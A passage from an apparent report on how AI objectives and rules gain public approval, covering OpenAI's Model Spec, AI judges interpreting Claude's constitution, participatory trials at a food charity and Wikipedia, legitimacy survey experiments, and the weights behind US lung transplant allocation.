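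The long version has a different weakness. Participants did not see the criteria that others had written, so only the person who wrote each of these criteria rated it. To combine the ratings, the researchers multiplied each criterion's average by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average. When people later compared pairs of answers, they preferred the one with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues state that the rubrics represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and publishing them did not commit the company to anything.

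### Who approves the texts now

Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff in research, safety, policy, legal and other departments comment on it. OpenAI does not name the approvers, and its description includes no vote by the board or by anyone outside the company.

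OpenAI published that account in March 2026. In October it reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays the company's position that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the models within those boundaries.

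There is no public record of a vote on OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution by either company's board, by a trust (such as the one that elects most of Anthropic's board) or by a public body. In the terms used earlier, outsiders can be consulted about both texts but cannot ratify them.

OpenAI says it has made many changes to the Spec in response to public comments. A published rule also helps people tell whether surprising behaviour is a fault or intended. The company argues that even a very capable model needs written rules, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide where the limits lie, and people would have nothing specific to debate.

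OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so the published rules are targets that a model may not meet. OpenAI lists several reasons for this, including that models can learn the wrong lesson from training or face situations that no training covered. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved over time, but notes that the comparison slightly disadvantages older models because they are judged by newer rules.

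Tests like these provide the direct measurement that the 2023 experiment lacked, but they need cases in which people know what the text requires. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the October version gives too little help with this, because many of its new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model or a reader how to handle difficult cases.

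### When AI judges read the same rule differently

Lawyers have worked for centuries on the difficulty of applying rules. To illustrate it, He and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under these laws during a deadly epidemic, and that a couple who seemed unaware of a lockdown wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe. When it later learned that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that confinement was now the greater harm. Two readings of "harm" led to opposite actions under the same laws.

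To find out how common such differences are, He and colleagues took 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and rewrote them as requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open AI models then judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of the conversations. One required answers to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required them to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

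These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement. A case counts as disagreement if even one of the five judges dissents, so judges who each departed independently from the usual reading only 13% of the time would fail to agree in half of the cases. The rules were also meant for choosing the better of two answers, which is often easier than deciding whether one answer complies. Many of the conversations probably had little to do with the rule. If someone asks for a soup recipe, it is hard to say whether the answer "recognises" a right to equality. This last problem also affects training, because the usual method does not check whether a rule applies to a case before using it.

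Even so, the experiment shows that approving the text leaves open which model will act as judge. The five models tended to read the rules broadly, but to different degrees, and for some rules most of them chose narrow readings. A developer could therefore change what the constitution rewards by changing the judge, even if the text stays the same.

Courts limit this freedom with rules of interpretation, precedents and appeals. He and his colleagues gave the AI judges similar guidance. They wrote 12 instructions based on methods that American lawyers use, including one to read the words narrowly and another to follow their broader purpose. They tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement.

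Their measure of disagreement is entropy. If a share *p* of the judges says that an answer complies, it is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Disagreement among five judges scores 0 when they all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges were given no instruction. The best instruction varied from rule to rule. Many instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. An approving body could adopt a method of interpretation along with the text, but it would have to test the method on each important rule.

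### Clearer wording and changed meaning

He and colleagues also tried to improve the rules by having an AI model propose new wordings and keeping those that reduced disagreement without straying too far from the original. Here, one judge model followed each of the 12 instructions in turn, to simulate interpreters with different habits. The table gives the average disagreement over the 5,000 conversations.

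| Original requirement, shortened | Revised requirement, shortened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
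| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The improvement is large for such small edits. Seven people compared the old and new rules, and in each case most saw no substantial change in meaning.

A committee should be more concerned about the first row. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose slavery, but it doesn't promote it either. The new rule is clearer because it requires less, and an answer that described slavery in a neutral tone might break the old rule but satisfy the new one. Some people would prefer the weaker duty because it spares users moral lectures, but that is a decision about how the model should behave. He and colleagues accept that more consistent judgments may not match what the people who made the rule intended. If a public body approved the original rule, it should also vote on the revision.

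All 12 interpreters in the test were the same model with different instructions, so the low scores do not prove that models from different developers would agree on the new wording.

Not everyone would want to remove all ambiguity, because broad rules can cope with cases that nobody foresaw. He and colleagues recognise that lawmakers sometimes choose broad rules for that reason. Such rules are workable in legal systems because judges explain their decisions and higher courts correct them. Legislatures also leave records of their debates, which help later readers work out the purpose of an unclear passage. The public constitution of 2023 came with votes but no comparable record of its intended meaning.

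### Provisions that record disagreement

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) consider how a country could write a constitution for its own publicly backed language model, with Denmark as the example. They want the text to be open to revision, divided into sections, and clear about the reasons for each provision and about who wrote it and for whom. They also want representatives of all the people affected to have real influence on it. They judge that Claude's constitution does not sufficiently cover some critical points in these requirements.

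Citizens would propose provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide. Each provision would carry one of three labels:

- **Settled:** the committee has agreed on a text without serious objection. Human rights and absolute limits on the model's behaviour start out in this category.
- **Contested:** people still disagree in good faith after an informed discussion. The constitution contains a main version and one or more minority versions, with a note of who supports each and why.
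- **Underdetermined:** the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for example when the answer depends on which country's law applies.

A disagreement can get the contested label only if it survives informed debate, comes from a recognisable section of the population and not just individuals, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The same committee would draft all the versions, because a separate body might write the minority's text less well. At regular reviews, the committee could drop the label or make a minority version the main one.

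The proposal resembles the way constitutional courts publish dissenting opinions, which later majorities sometimes adopt. It would also make an unfair process easier to detect, because readers could see if the same group kept losing. The public constitution of 2023, by contrast, contains only the statements that won. OpenAI could have used the same approach with its survey, keeping support for tailored political content in the Spec as a minority position with the company's objection beside it.

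Beltoft and colleagues suggest that a model asked about a contested matter could present the range of reasonable views, follow the main version unless a particular service has chosen another, or pass the case to a human. They leave that choice to the people who train and deploy the model, who would in effect decide how much a minority version counts.

Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a computer simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers and half citizens chosen by lot. Some of the citizens acted in bad faith. In a capture attack, 90% of the provisions they proposed were harmful, compared with 5% of those from honest citizens. In a dilution attack, bad-faith citizens challenged every provision they reviewed, to overload the committee with false disputes. Honest committee members recognised a harmful provision 85% of the time, and those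 acting in bad faith voted for one 95% of the time. A provision passed with half of the votes.

A run of the simulation counted as a success if at least 90% of the provisions in the final text were harmless. At least 95% of runs succeeded when up to 55% of citizens acted in bad faith under capture attacks, up to 80% under dilution attacks, and up to 65% under a mixture of the two.

Most of this resilience comes from the simulation's assumption that all developers are honest. If 55% of citizens acted in bad faith, they would hold about 14 of the 25 citizen seats. A harmful provision would then get, on average, about 13 votes from them and 5 mistaken votes from the 36 honest members, well short of the 25 it needs. If every citizen acted in bad faith, it would get 27 or 28 votes on average and would usually pass.

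Changing the number of developers confirms this. When at least three quarters of citizens acted in bad faith, a committee with 75% developers rejected almost every harmful provision, while almost everything adopted by a committee with 25% developers was harmful. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that filling the committee with developers takes power away from citizens. The assumption also removes the conflict of interest that led Kasy and others to ask for public control. A company's staff might honestly reject harmful rules and still vote against one that would cost the company money. The bootstrapping problem also returns, because somebody has to decide the share of seats before the committee exists.

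The simulation is more convincing about workload. The committee could handle 20 items per round, but citizens submitted 20 new proposals each round as well as their challenges. Even with no bad faith, 465 items were waiting after 100 rounds, and only 77% of the harmless proposals had made it into the text. Averaged over all levels of bad faith, dilution left a queue of 2,737 items and cut that share to 40%. A real committee would need enough staff to keep up, or its opponents could overwhelm it with submissions.

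The simulation also gives every provision a fixed label, harmful or harmless, which the honest members usually get right. In the disputes OpenAI's survey found over erotica and political persuasion, people disagreed about what was harmful, and committees had no established answer to consult.

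## Trials with affected people, and surveys on whether their say makes decisions acceptable

Researchers have also taken such disputes directly to the people involved in a service. This practice, called participatory design, began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way to involve workers in planning their own jobs. The best-documented trial with an allocation algorithm took place at a food charity.

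### Voting models at a food charity

412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh collects surplus food from shops and caterers and asks volunteers to drive it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its dispatchers decided where each donation went, and a dispatcher might handle more than 100 on a busy day. They often chose what was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to reduce the work and spread the food more evenly, but its staff did not know how much extra driving a fairer distribution was worth. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves time but can favour places with less need.

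For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices between two imaginary organisations that differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and other factors. A program fitted weights to these choices, much as developers fit a reward model to judges' choices. Participants who continued also wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to each factor. Fifteen people then compared their two models, and ten chose the learned one while five chose their own rules.

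The two methods could bring out different priorities in the same person. One employee's written rules favoured poorer areas, but her choices between pairs gave more weight to travel time, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She kept the model learned from her choices. A man from a recipient organisation kept his written rules, although they matched only 76% of his answers on new pairs, while the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should follow principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. An organiser who offers only one of these methods may therefore influence the objective before anyone votes.

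For each donation, the 23 models ranked the available organisations. The program combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives an organisation more points the higher each model ranks it. A dispatcher saw the twelve organisations with the most points and made the final choice.

The models' votes had different weights. All but one of the participants the researchers asked thought influence should depend on a person's role, so the researchers averaged the proposals for each group's share and divided that share equally among the group's members.

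| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

One employee therefore had about five times as much influence as one recipient organisation. Participants from every group accepted this kind of imbalance because the staff knew the whole operation. Even the donors gave themselves little weight. Letting participants set the voting shares partly solves the bootstrapping problem, but the researchers had already decided which groups to invite.

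Lee and colleagues did not invite the people who ate the food, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about deliveries to judge the effects on everyone else. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The participants had volunteered in response to an email, and all but one were white.

### Results of the food trial

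The researchers tested the collective algorithm by running it on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and comparing its choices with those the dispatchers had made. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
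| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, yet the typical trip was shorter. The dispatchers could evidently have improved both fairness and distance. Lee and colleagues suggest that they tended to remember organisations they had used recently. An algorithm that considered every organisation each time might have done better regardless of who set its weights. The trial included no algorithm designed by the staff alone, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from participation and how much from automation. The simulation checked opening hours and food types but could not show whether an organisation would have accepted the food or a volunteer would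 have made the trip.

The interviews are better evidence about participation itself. All the participants said that the charity's concern for fairness and its openness to different groups made them trust it and the algorithm more. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, in some cases because they had found the decisions hard. The staff discovered that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour large organisations, and that they had overestimated how much volunteers cared about travel time.

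One volunteer, by contrast, trusted the charity less after seeing that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, although she still called the algorithm fair. Her reaction was reasonable, because she had learned something true about the people running the service. The others' increased trust is harder to interpret, because they had chosen to take part and spent many hours with the researchers, and none of their organisations had yet lost a donation because of the algorithm. Three of them also found it hard to think of an alternative to the Borda count, so they approved it without comparing it with other methods they knew.

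The platform that 412 Food Rescue uses later introduced a similar tool, after further work with researchers including Lee. Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* explains that the tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves others up the list if they are close to the donor or have not received food for a while. The account mentions no voting or models built by participants. Distance and time since the last donation were also the factors the charity's staff had weighted most heavily in the trial, while the other groups had spread their weights more evenly. The platform wanted to include figures on food insecurity but left them out because they were not available everywhere, and a trial participant who had put poverty first could not have prevented this.

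### Error thresholds on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers had more control over how they used an algorithm, but less over whether it existed. From 2015, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, ran a service called ORES that estimated the probability that an edit was damaging. Volunteers built tools that used its scores. Some tools highlighted suspicious edits for a person to check, and others were bots that undid edits automatically.

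These uses need different thresholds. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) reproduces figures from a test set of 19,445 edits to English Wikipedia. The model's ordinary yes-or-no prediction identified 412 of the 743 damaging edits but also labelled 713 good edits as damaging. That might be tolerable in a list for human reviewers, but a bot that undid all 1,125 flagged edits would mostly be undoing good ones.

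ORES let developers ask for a threshold by describing the errors they could accept. The developer of an automatic bot could require at least 90% of flagged edits to be damaging and ask for the threshold that caught the most damage within that limit. The developer of a tool for human reviewers could require it to catch at least 75% of damaging edits and ask for the threshold that left the fewest edits to check. In one example, the second request produced a threshold of about 0.3, which reduced the number of edits to check by 88%. Out of 10,000 edits, reviewers would check 1,200, about 260 of them damaging and 940 fine, and would miss about 85 damaging edits.

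This is a useful form of approval, because people can agree on the errors they will tolerate without understanding the score. The service could also recalculate the threshold when the model changed, so a decision about errors still applied to the next version. A fixed threshold of 0.3 might have quite a different effect after retraining. But many volunteer developers knew little about machine learning, as *PreCall* (2019) points out, and could ignore the tool and choose a poor threshold.

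That happened on Spanish Wikipedia, where PatruBOT, a volunteer's bot, began undoing edits at far too low a threshold. Confused editors complained to the ORES team, which had not known about the bot. The editors reviewed its mistakes together on a public page and agreed that it should stop, and a volunteer administrator blocked its account. A replacement with a higher threshold took over in 2018. Halfaker and Geiger present this as successful self-government. Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, give a less favourable account, in which the bot ran for weeks and was wrong 75% of the time, and the community could not turn it off. Halfaker is an author of both papers. The block shows that the community could stop the bot, but the bot could have undone many people's good edits before the community agreed to block it.

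Smith and colleagues interviewed 16 people connected with ORES and concluded that those affected should choose the thresholds and the acceptable balance of errors. The editors generally preferred tools that flag too many edits to tools that miss damaging ones, as long as a person made the final decision. Newcomers might prefer fewer false alarms, since earlier research had found that many left after automated tools undid their first edits. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers were hard to recruit, and only one of the editors they interviewed had made as few as about 300 edits. A vote among established editors would also miss newcomers' views.

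The volunteers also influenced what the models predicted. Reviewers explained that they treated vandalism differently from honest mistakes, so the ORES team built a separate model to predict whether an edit was made in good faith. On Basque Wikipedia, a volunteer objected that the article quality model gave too much weight to category links. The team removed the links from the model, and editors found that the new version matched their idea of quality better, although its measured accuracy fell slightly.

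Dutch Wikipedians at first opposed a model of article quality because they doubted that an algorithm could measure what they cared about. They agreed to a trial after learning that it would use their own quality scale and affect only people who switched it on. Their agreement was close to ratification, but the ORES team had reserved the right to approve, change or remove any model. Halfaker and Geiger note that the team could have required a community's agreement before adding a model, or added models by default and removed them if a community objected.

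Automoderator, a newer tool, undoes edits that score above a threshold each community can set, according to the Wikimedia Foundation. In *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator*, the Foundation warned communities that an update on 19 November 2025 would stop the tool until a local administrator turned it back on. For a body worried about new versions, this is a better default than automatic renewal, although an administrator can restart the tool without a vote.

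### Fairness rules in child protection

A wrong score on Wikipedia usually means that someone loses an edit. In child protection, a low threshold for opening an investigation can subject a blameless family to one, and a high threshold can leave a child in danger. Many people have views about such errors but have never heard of the statistical definitions of fairness that developers use.

The definitions can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose there are two groups of 100 children, with 20 at serious risk in the first and 10 in the second, and a model flags all of them along with some who are safe. If the agency wants to investigate the same number in each group, say 25, it will wrongly investigate 5 of the 80 safe children in the first group (6%) and 15 of the 90 in the second (17%). If it instead wants to wrongly investigate the same share of safe children in each group, say 10%, it must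 investigate 28 children in the first group and 19 in the second.

Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, developed a way to ask people about such choices. Participants explored the data and a model's predictions on a screen while an interviewer asked what they thought was fair and why. The researchers found that this let people express their views on fairness comprehensively. The method suits the subject because a person may support equal treatment in general, then change their mind about what it means when they see a particular family's case. The interviews gave the researchers material for design decisions, but participants had no power to make those decisions.

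### Critiques of participatory projects

The child-protection interviews are typical in this respect. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review by Fernando Delgado and colleagues, describes practice as varied and lacking shared principles. It places projects on a scale like Arnstein's ladder, from consultation to control by the participants. Most projects consulted people about limited questions, and few let them decide what a system was for. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, many practitioners want more participation but face practical constraints, so some use substitutes, such as people who stand in for those affected or algorithms that imitate their views.

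Mona Sloane and colleagues made an influential criticism of such projects in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warn of "participation-washing", a danger much like Abiri's "legitimacy-washing". They also point out that much participation is unpaid work. For example, people who solve picture puzzles to prove they are human may be labelling training data without knowing it. They want organisations to recognise this work and build long relationships with particular communities, and they distrust methods that are claimed to work everywhere.

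*Power to the People?* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, argues that participation can help communities build technology for their own purposes, but that companies can also use it to get better data or a better reputation. The paper's examples range from a food-donation service to Turkopticon, a tool with which low-paid online workers rate their employers. It also notes that staying away can be a form of participation. This is a problem for any trial that recruits volunteers, because the people who refuse to take part may be the strongest opponents, and the resulting weights don't reflect their refusal.

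Defenders of participation can point out that even limited involvement has changed real systems. Italian Wikipedians found that ORES treated "ha", a form of the Italian verb "to have", as a sign of English-language vandalism, and the team corrected it without needing a representative vote. This argument is weaker when people disagree about aims, since a developer who welcomes corrections may still ignore objections. Protest sometimes works better then. Smith and colleagues report that public bodies in St Paul, Minnesota, agreed without involving residents to use pupils' data to predict juvenile delinquency, and abandoned the plan after an outcry.

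Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, accept that much participation is superficial, but argue that projects designed for a single setting are hard to repeat elsewhere, so few organisations adopt them and better methods do not develop. They therefore see close attention to one community, which Sloane and colleagues regard as a strength, as an obstacle to wider use. The food trial supports both views. It took a year to involve 23 people, but it taught the charity things that a standard survey would probably have missed.

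### Attempts to make participation larger

Vineis and colleagues propose a general method in which each affected group has a reward function that scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. A predictive model estimates how likely each outcome is. A group's expected reward for an action is the average of the group's scores for that action, weighted by those probabilities. A "compromise function" then chooses an action for everyone.

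The choice of compromise function can determine the result. In a hypothetical example, a bank can refuse a loan, lend half the amount or lend all of it.

| Action | Bank's expected reward | Applicant's expected reward | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lend half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Lend all | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

A rule that maximises the total would lend the full amount, while one that protects whoever does worse would lend half. Vineis and colleagues let the system's users choose how to measure success, and the program selects the rule that scores best on those measures. This makes the trade-off easier to see but gives the final decision to whoever chooses the measures. The method assumes that people report their preferences honestly. It also lets developers generate the rewards artificially, so a system could contain a reward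 function for benefit applicants that no applicant contributed to.

In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to contribute whole language models. They approached 236 researchers and received 61 models that academic laboratories had trained for their own purposes. They combined up to 32 of these models in 14 ways, ranging from sending each question to the most suitable model to training the models together. The best combinations outperformed the strongest comparison models by up to 15.42% across 15 tasks. Some of those comparison models were larger than all 32 contributions combined, although most comparisons were with open models from around 2024.

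The contributors decided what their own models were for and could withdraw them later. But Feng and colleagues set the objective of the whole system, because they chose the 15 tasks, kept the 32 models that did best on them and used results on the same kinds of task to guide many of the combinations. The contributors were also AI researchers, not people affected by a particular system. The experiment is good evidence that many groups can build a capable system together, but it does not show how they would agree on what it should do.

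*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for distributing public funding in which a citizens' committee had a more direct influence on the objective. The algorithm counted citizens' votes and their evaluations of projects. The committee defined the areas in which projects should have an effect, and these became parameters of the algorithm before it selected any projects. Setting these parameters first avoids the difficulty that Cnaf's committee faced when it questioned a target after the agency had built the model.

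### Survey experiments on legitimacy

Trials like these involve too few people to show how the wider public reacts. Survey researchers instead give many people short descriptions of a decision, called vignettes, and vary one detail at a time. If two groups read the same vignette except that one version includes a right of appeal, any difference between their ratings must be due to the right of appeal or to chance.

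Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman used this method in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022) to study decisions by companies. They varied the importance of the decision, its outcome, the data behind it and how the company governed the algorithm. Good outcomes made decisions seem more legitimate. Notices and impact assessments, both common in practice, generally didn't have this effect. A stronger safeguard, such as a chance to appeal, helped when the outcome was bad. But neither a good outcome nor a chance to appeal made up for using arbitrary or morally dubious factors, such as the day of the week or race.

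People in this experiment therefore responded to both process and outcome, and the effect of one depended on the other. The finding about dubious factors matters most for approving objectives, because it suggests that people also judge what a system takes into account. A committee's approval of a bad factor might do little to make the resulting decisions acceptable. An appeal differs from a vote, however, because it gives one person a chance to reverse a decision already made. A vote on an objective affects everyone in advance and may not help an individual whom the system gets wrong.

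In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich report an online experiment in which 572 people read about decisions by EU politicians, by an AI system or by both together. Participants rated politicians alone highest for input legitimacy, which depends on whether citizens can take part. They rated politicians who worked with AI about as highly as politicians alone for throughput legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the process, and for output legitimacy, which concerns the results. They tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

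This suggests that people do not expect AI to improve political decisions enough to make up for losing their own influence. The experiment compared decision-makers, not ways of choosing an AI system's objective, so it does not establish that a vote on the objective would restore that influence. An AI that followed an objective approved by parliament might seem more like a civil servant carrying out a law than an independent ruler.

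More generally, participants who read that an invented company refused someone a loan have lost nothing themselves, and they can't discover that the promised appeal takes a year or that nobody reads the forms. They also tend to take the description of the process at face value. If a vignette states that affected people helped to design a system, a higher rating measures the appeal of that statement, which an organisation could make even if the consultation had no effect on the design. One-time ratings from people the system doesn't affect also can't show whether those it does affect would still accept it after several years of decisions that went against them.

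Simulations can follow a system for longer but must assume how people react. Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025), in *Do You Trust the Process?*, simulated an aid organisation whose clients refuse its services if they lose trust in it. After each round, a client's trust becomes

new trust = *δ*[*λu* + (1 − *λ*)*f*] + (1 − *δ*) × old trust

Here *u* is the benefit the client has received and *f* is how equally the organisation has treated the client's neighbours. The number *λ* sets how much personal benefit matters, and *δ* sets how quickly trust changes. Both *u* and *f* describe outcomes, and no term represents a say in the decision. The simulation can therefore be used to explore what happens if trust depends on results, but not to test whether participation increases trust.

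### A vote between redistribution rules

In an experiment by Raphael Koster and colleagues, people played for money under the rules before voting on them. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) describes an online game for four people, where one player often started with more coins than the other three. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

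Researchers compared three familiar rules. In a made-up round, a rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and three poorer players each contribute all 4 of their coins. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

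The researchers also had an AI system design a rule. They trained simulated players to contribute and vote as people had in earlier games, then trained the system to find a rule that would win those players' votes. The rule it found reduced the initial inequality by rewarding people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, and it gave very little to anyone who contributed much less than half. Real people then played under both this rule and one of the familiar ones, and a majority voted for the AI's rule.

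Players could judge the rule by what happened to them, without reading its parameters. This makes trials an attractive way to approve a learned objective that nobody can easily read, at least where a trial is cheap and its effects are reversible. A welfare agency could hardly ask families to live under several versions of a fraud model and then choose one. Players also saw only the situations that came up in their own games, so their approval would not cover how a rule behaves in rare cases.

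The vote also depended on the mix of players. With one rich player and three poorer ones, a system trained to win votes can gain them by favouring the three, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a majority could exploit a minority in this way. The researchers, not the players, chose popularity as the AI's objective. The players could accept or reject the resulting rule, but they had no vote on whether popularity was the right objective.

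## The vote on lung transplant weights in the United States

Unlike the players in the redistribution game, the people who approve the rules for distributing donor lungs in the United States can't try them out first, so they rely on simulations and argument. Their votes are unusually well documented. The rules are a scoring formula that includes fitted survival models, not modern machine learning.

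The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 established the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which keeps the national waiting list and decides how to rank the patients on it. A committee of lung specialists and patient representatives proposes changes to the lung rules, and the network's board of directors votes on them. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

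### The composite allocation score

When a donor's lungs become available, a computer gives each suitable candidate a composite allocation score out of 100. The regional organisation that arranges the donation is supposed to offer the lungs to candidates in order of their scores. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the score's weights before and after the change the board approved in November 2025.

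| Attribute | Points go to candidates who | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | are likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | are likely to survive the five years after one | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | can accept lungs from fewer donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies | would react against more donors' tissue | 5 | 4.72 |
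| Height | fit fewer donors' lungs | 5 | 4.72 |
| Childhood | joined the list before the age of 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Living donation | once donated an organ themselves | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | are in a hospital near the donor's | 10 | 15 |

The first two attributes depend on statistical models. One estimates how many of the next 365 days a candidate would live without a transplant, using facts such as age, diagnosis, need for oxygen and how far the person can walk in six minutes. The other estimates how many of the 1,826 days after a transplant the same person would live. For adults, the old formula turned the first estimate, *d*, into points as follows:

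points = 25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

A candidate expected to live the whole year without a transplant gets no points, and one expected to die at once gets 25. Someone with an expected 182 days, about half the year, gets 4.2 points, and someone with 73 days gets 12.6. Candidates therefore get most of the points only when they are close to death. Points for survival after a transplant are proportional to the expected days, so half of the possible days earns half of the points.

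A body that approves "25% for urgency" has therefore also approved a model and a curve. At the same 25% weight, a straight line would have given the candidate with half a year to live 12.5 points, three times as many as the curve did.

### From paired comparisons to target outcomes

To set the weights, the network first ran a public exercise in which people compared attributes in pairs. For example, a participant might say that urgency matters twice as much as survival after a transplant and six times as much as distance, and that survival matters three times as much as distance. These answers fit a ratio of 6 to 3 to 1, which gives weights of 60% for urgency, 30% for survival and 10% for distance.

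Real answers are often less consistent. If the participant thought that survival mattered only twice as much as distance, no weights would fit all three answers. A common solution is to take each attribute, multiply its ratios to all three attributes (counting 1 for itself), and take the cube root. Rescaling the results to total 100% gives weights of 61%, 27% and 12%.

Many people can take part in such an exercise, and nobody needs to understand the full formula. But participants compare attributes in the abstract. They can't know how many more patients would die if distance had a weight of 12% instead of 10%. A weight is also a poor measure of importance, for the reasons given earlier.

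Valapour and colleagues report that the network assigned 15% to candidate biology and 20% to patient access on the basis of several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis, which infers weights from choices. The policy eventually gave patient access 25%. The committee wanted to know more about the consequences before settling the weights for urgency, survival after a transplant and placement efficiency.

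A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit that ran the transplant network, built a tool to help choose the weights. Committees had usually picked a few sets of weights, simulated the results and started again if they disliked them. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes the reverse procedure, in which members debate the outcomes they want and a program looks for weights that produce them.

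The difficulty was speed. The official simulator replayed the allocation of lungs between 2009 and 2011 under a proposed policy, and each run took a long time. The team's method was to run it on many random sets of weights and then fit a simple approximation to each outcome. For deaths, it looked like this:

deaths ≈ *β*₁*w*₁ + *β*₂*w*₂ + … + *β*₆*w*₆ + *γ*

Here *w*₁ to *w*₆ are the weights of the six main attributes, and the other numbers come from the simulations. Because each approximation is a weighted sum, a standard optimisation program can find the best weights within seconds.

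Members could set targets on an interactive dashboard. In one demonstration, the user asked for the fewest deaths, a median journey of at most 200 nautical miles (370 km) for the lungs, and no fall in the transplant rate for children under 12. The tool returned weights that reduced simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932. If no weights could meet all the targets, it found those that came closest. Users could also limit differences in transplant rates between patients of different sex, age, height or blood group.

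Someone still had to choose the tool's objective by deciding which outcome to minimise, which to limit and where to set each limit. But a limit on deaths or on the distance lungs travel is much easier to debate than a number such as 0.1 in a formula.

### The bend in the curve at 10%

Lungs that travel further can reach sicker patients, but the journeys cost more and take longer. To measure this trade-off, the team set a series of maximum distances and, for each one, found the policy with the fewest waiting-list deaths that did not widen the gaps between groups of patients. It then plotted deaths against distance.

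The committee gave placement efficiency a weight of 10%, which was about where the curve bent. With a lower weight, lungs travelled further but few additional patients survived, while a higher weight shortened journeys but quickly increased deaths.

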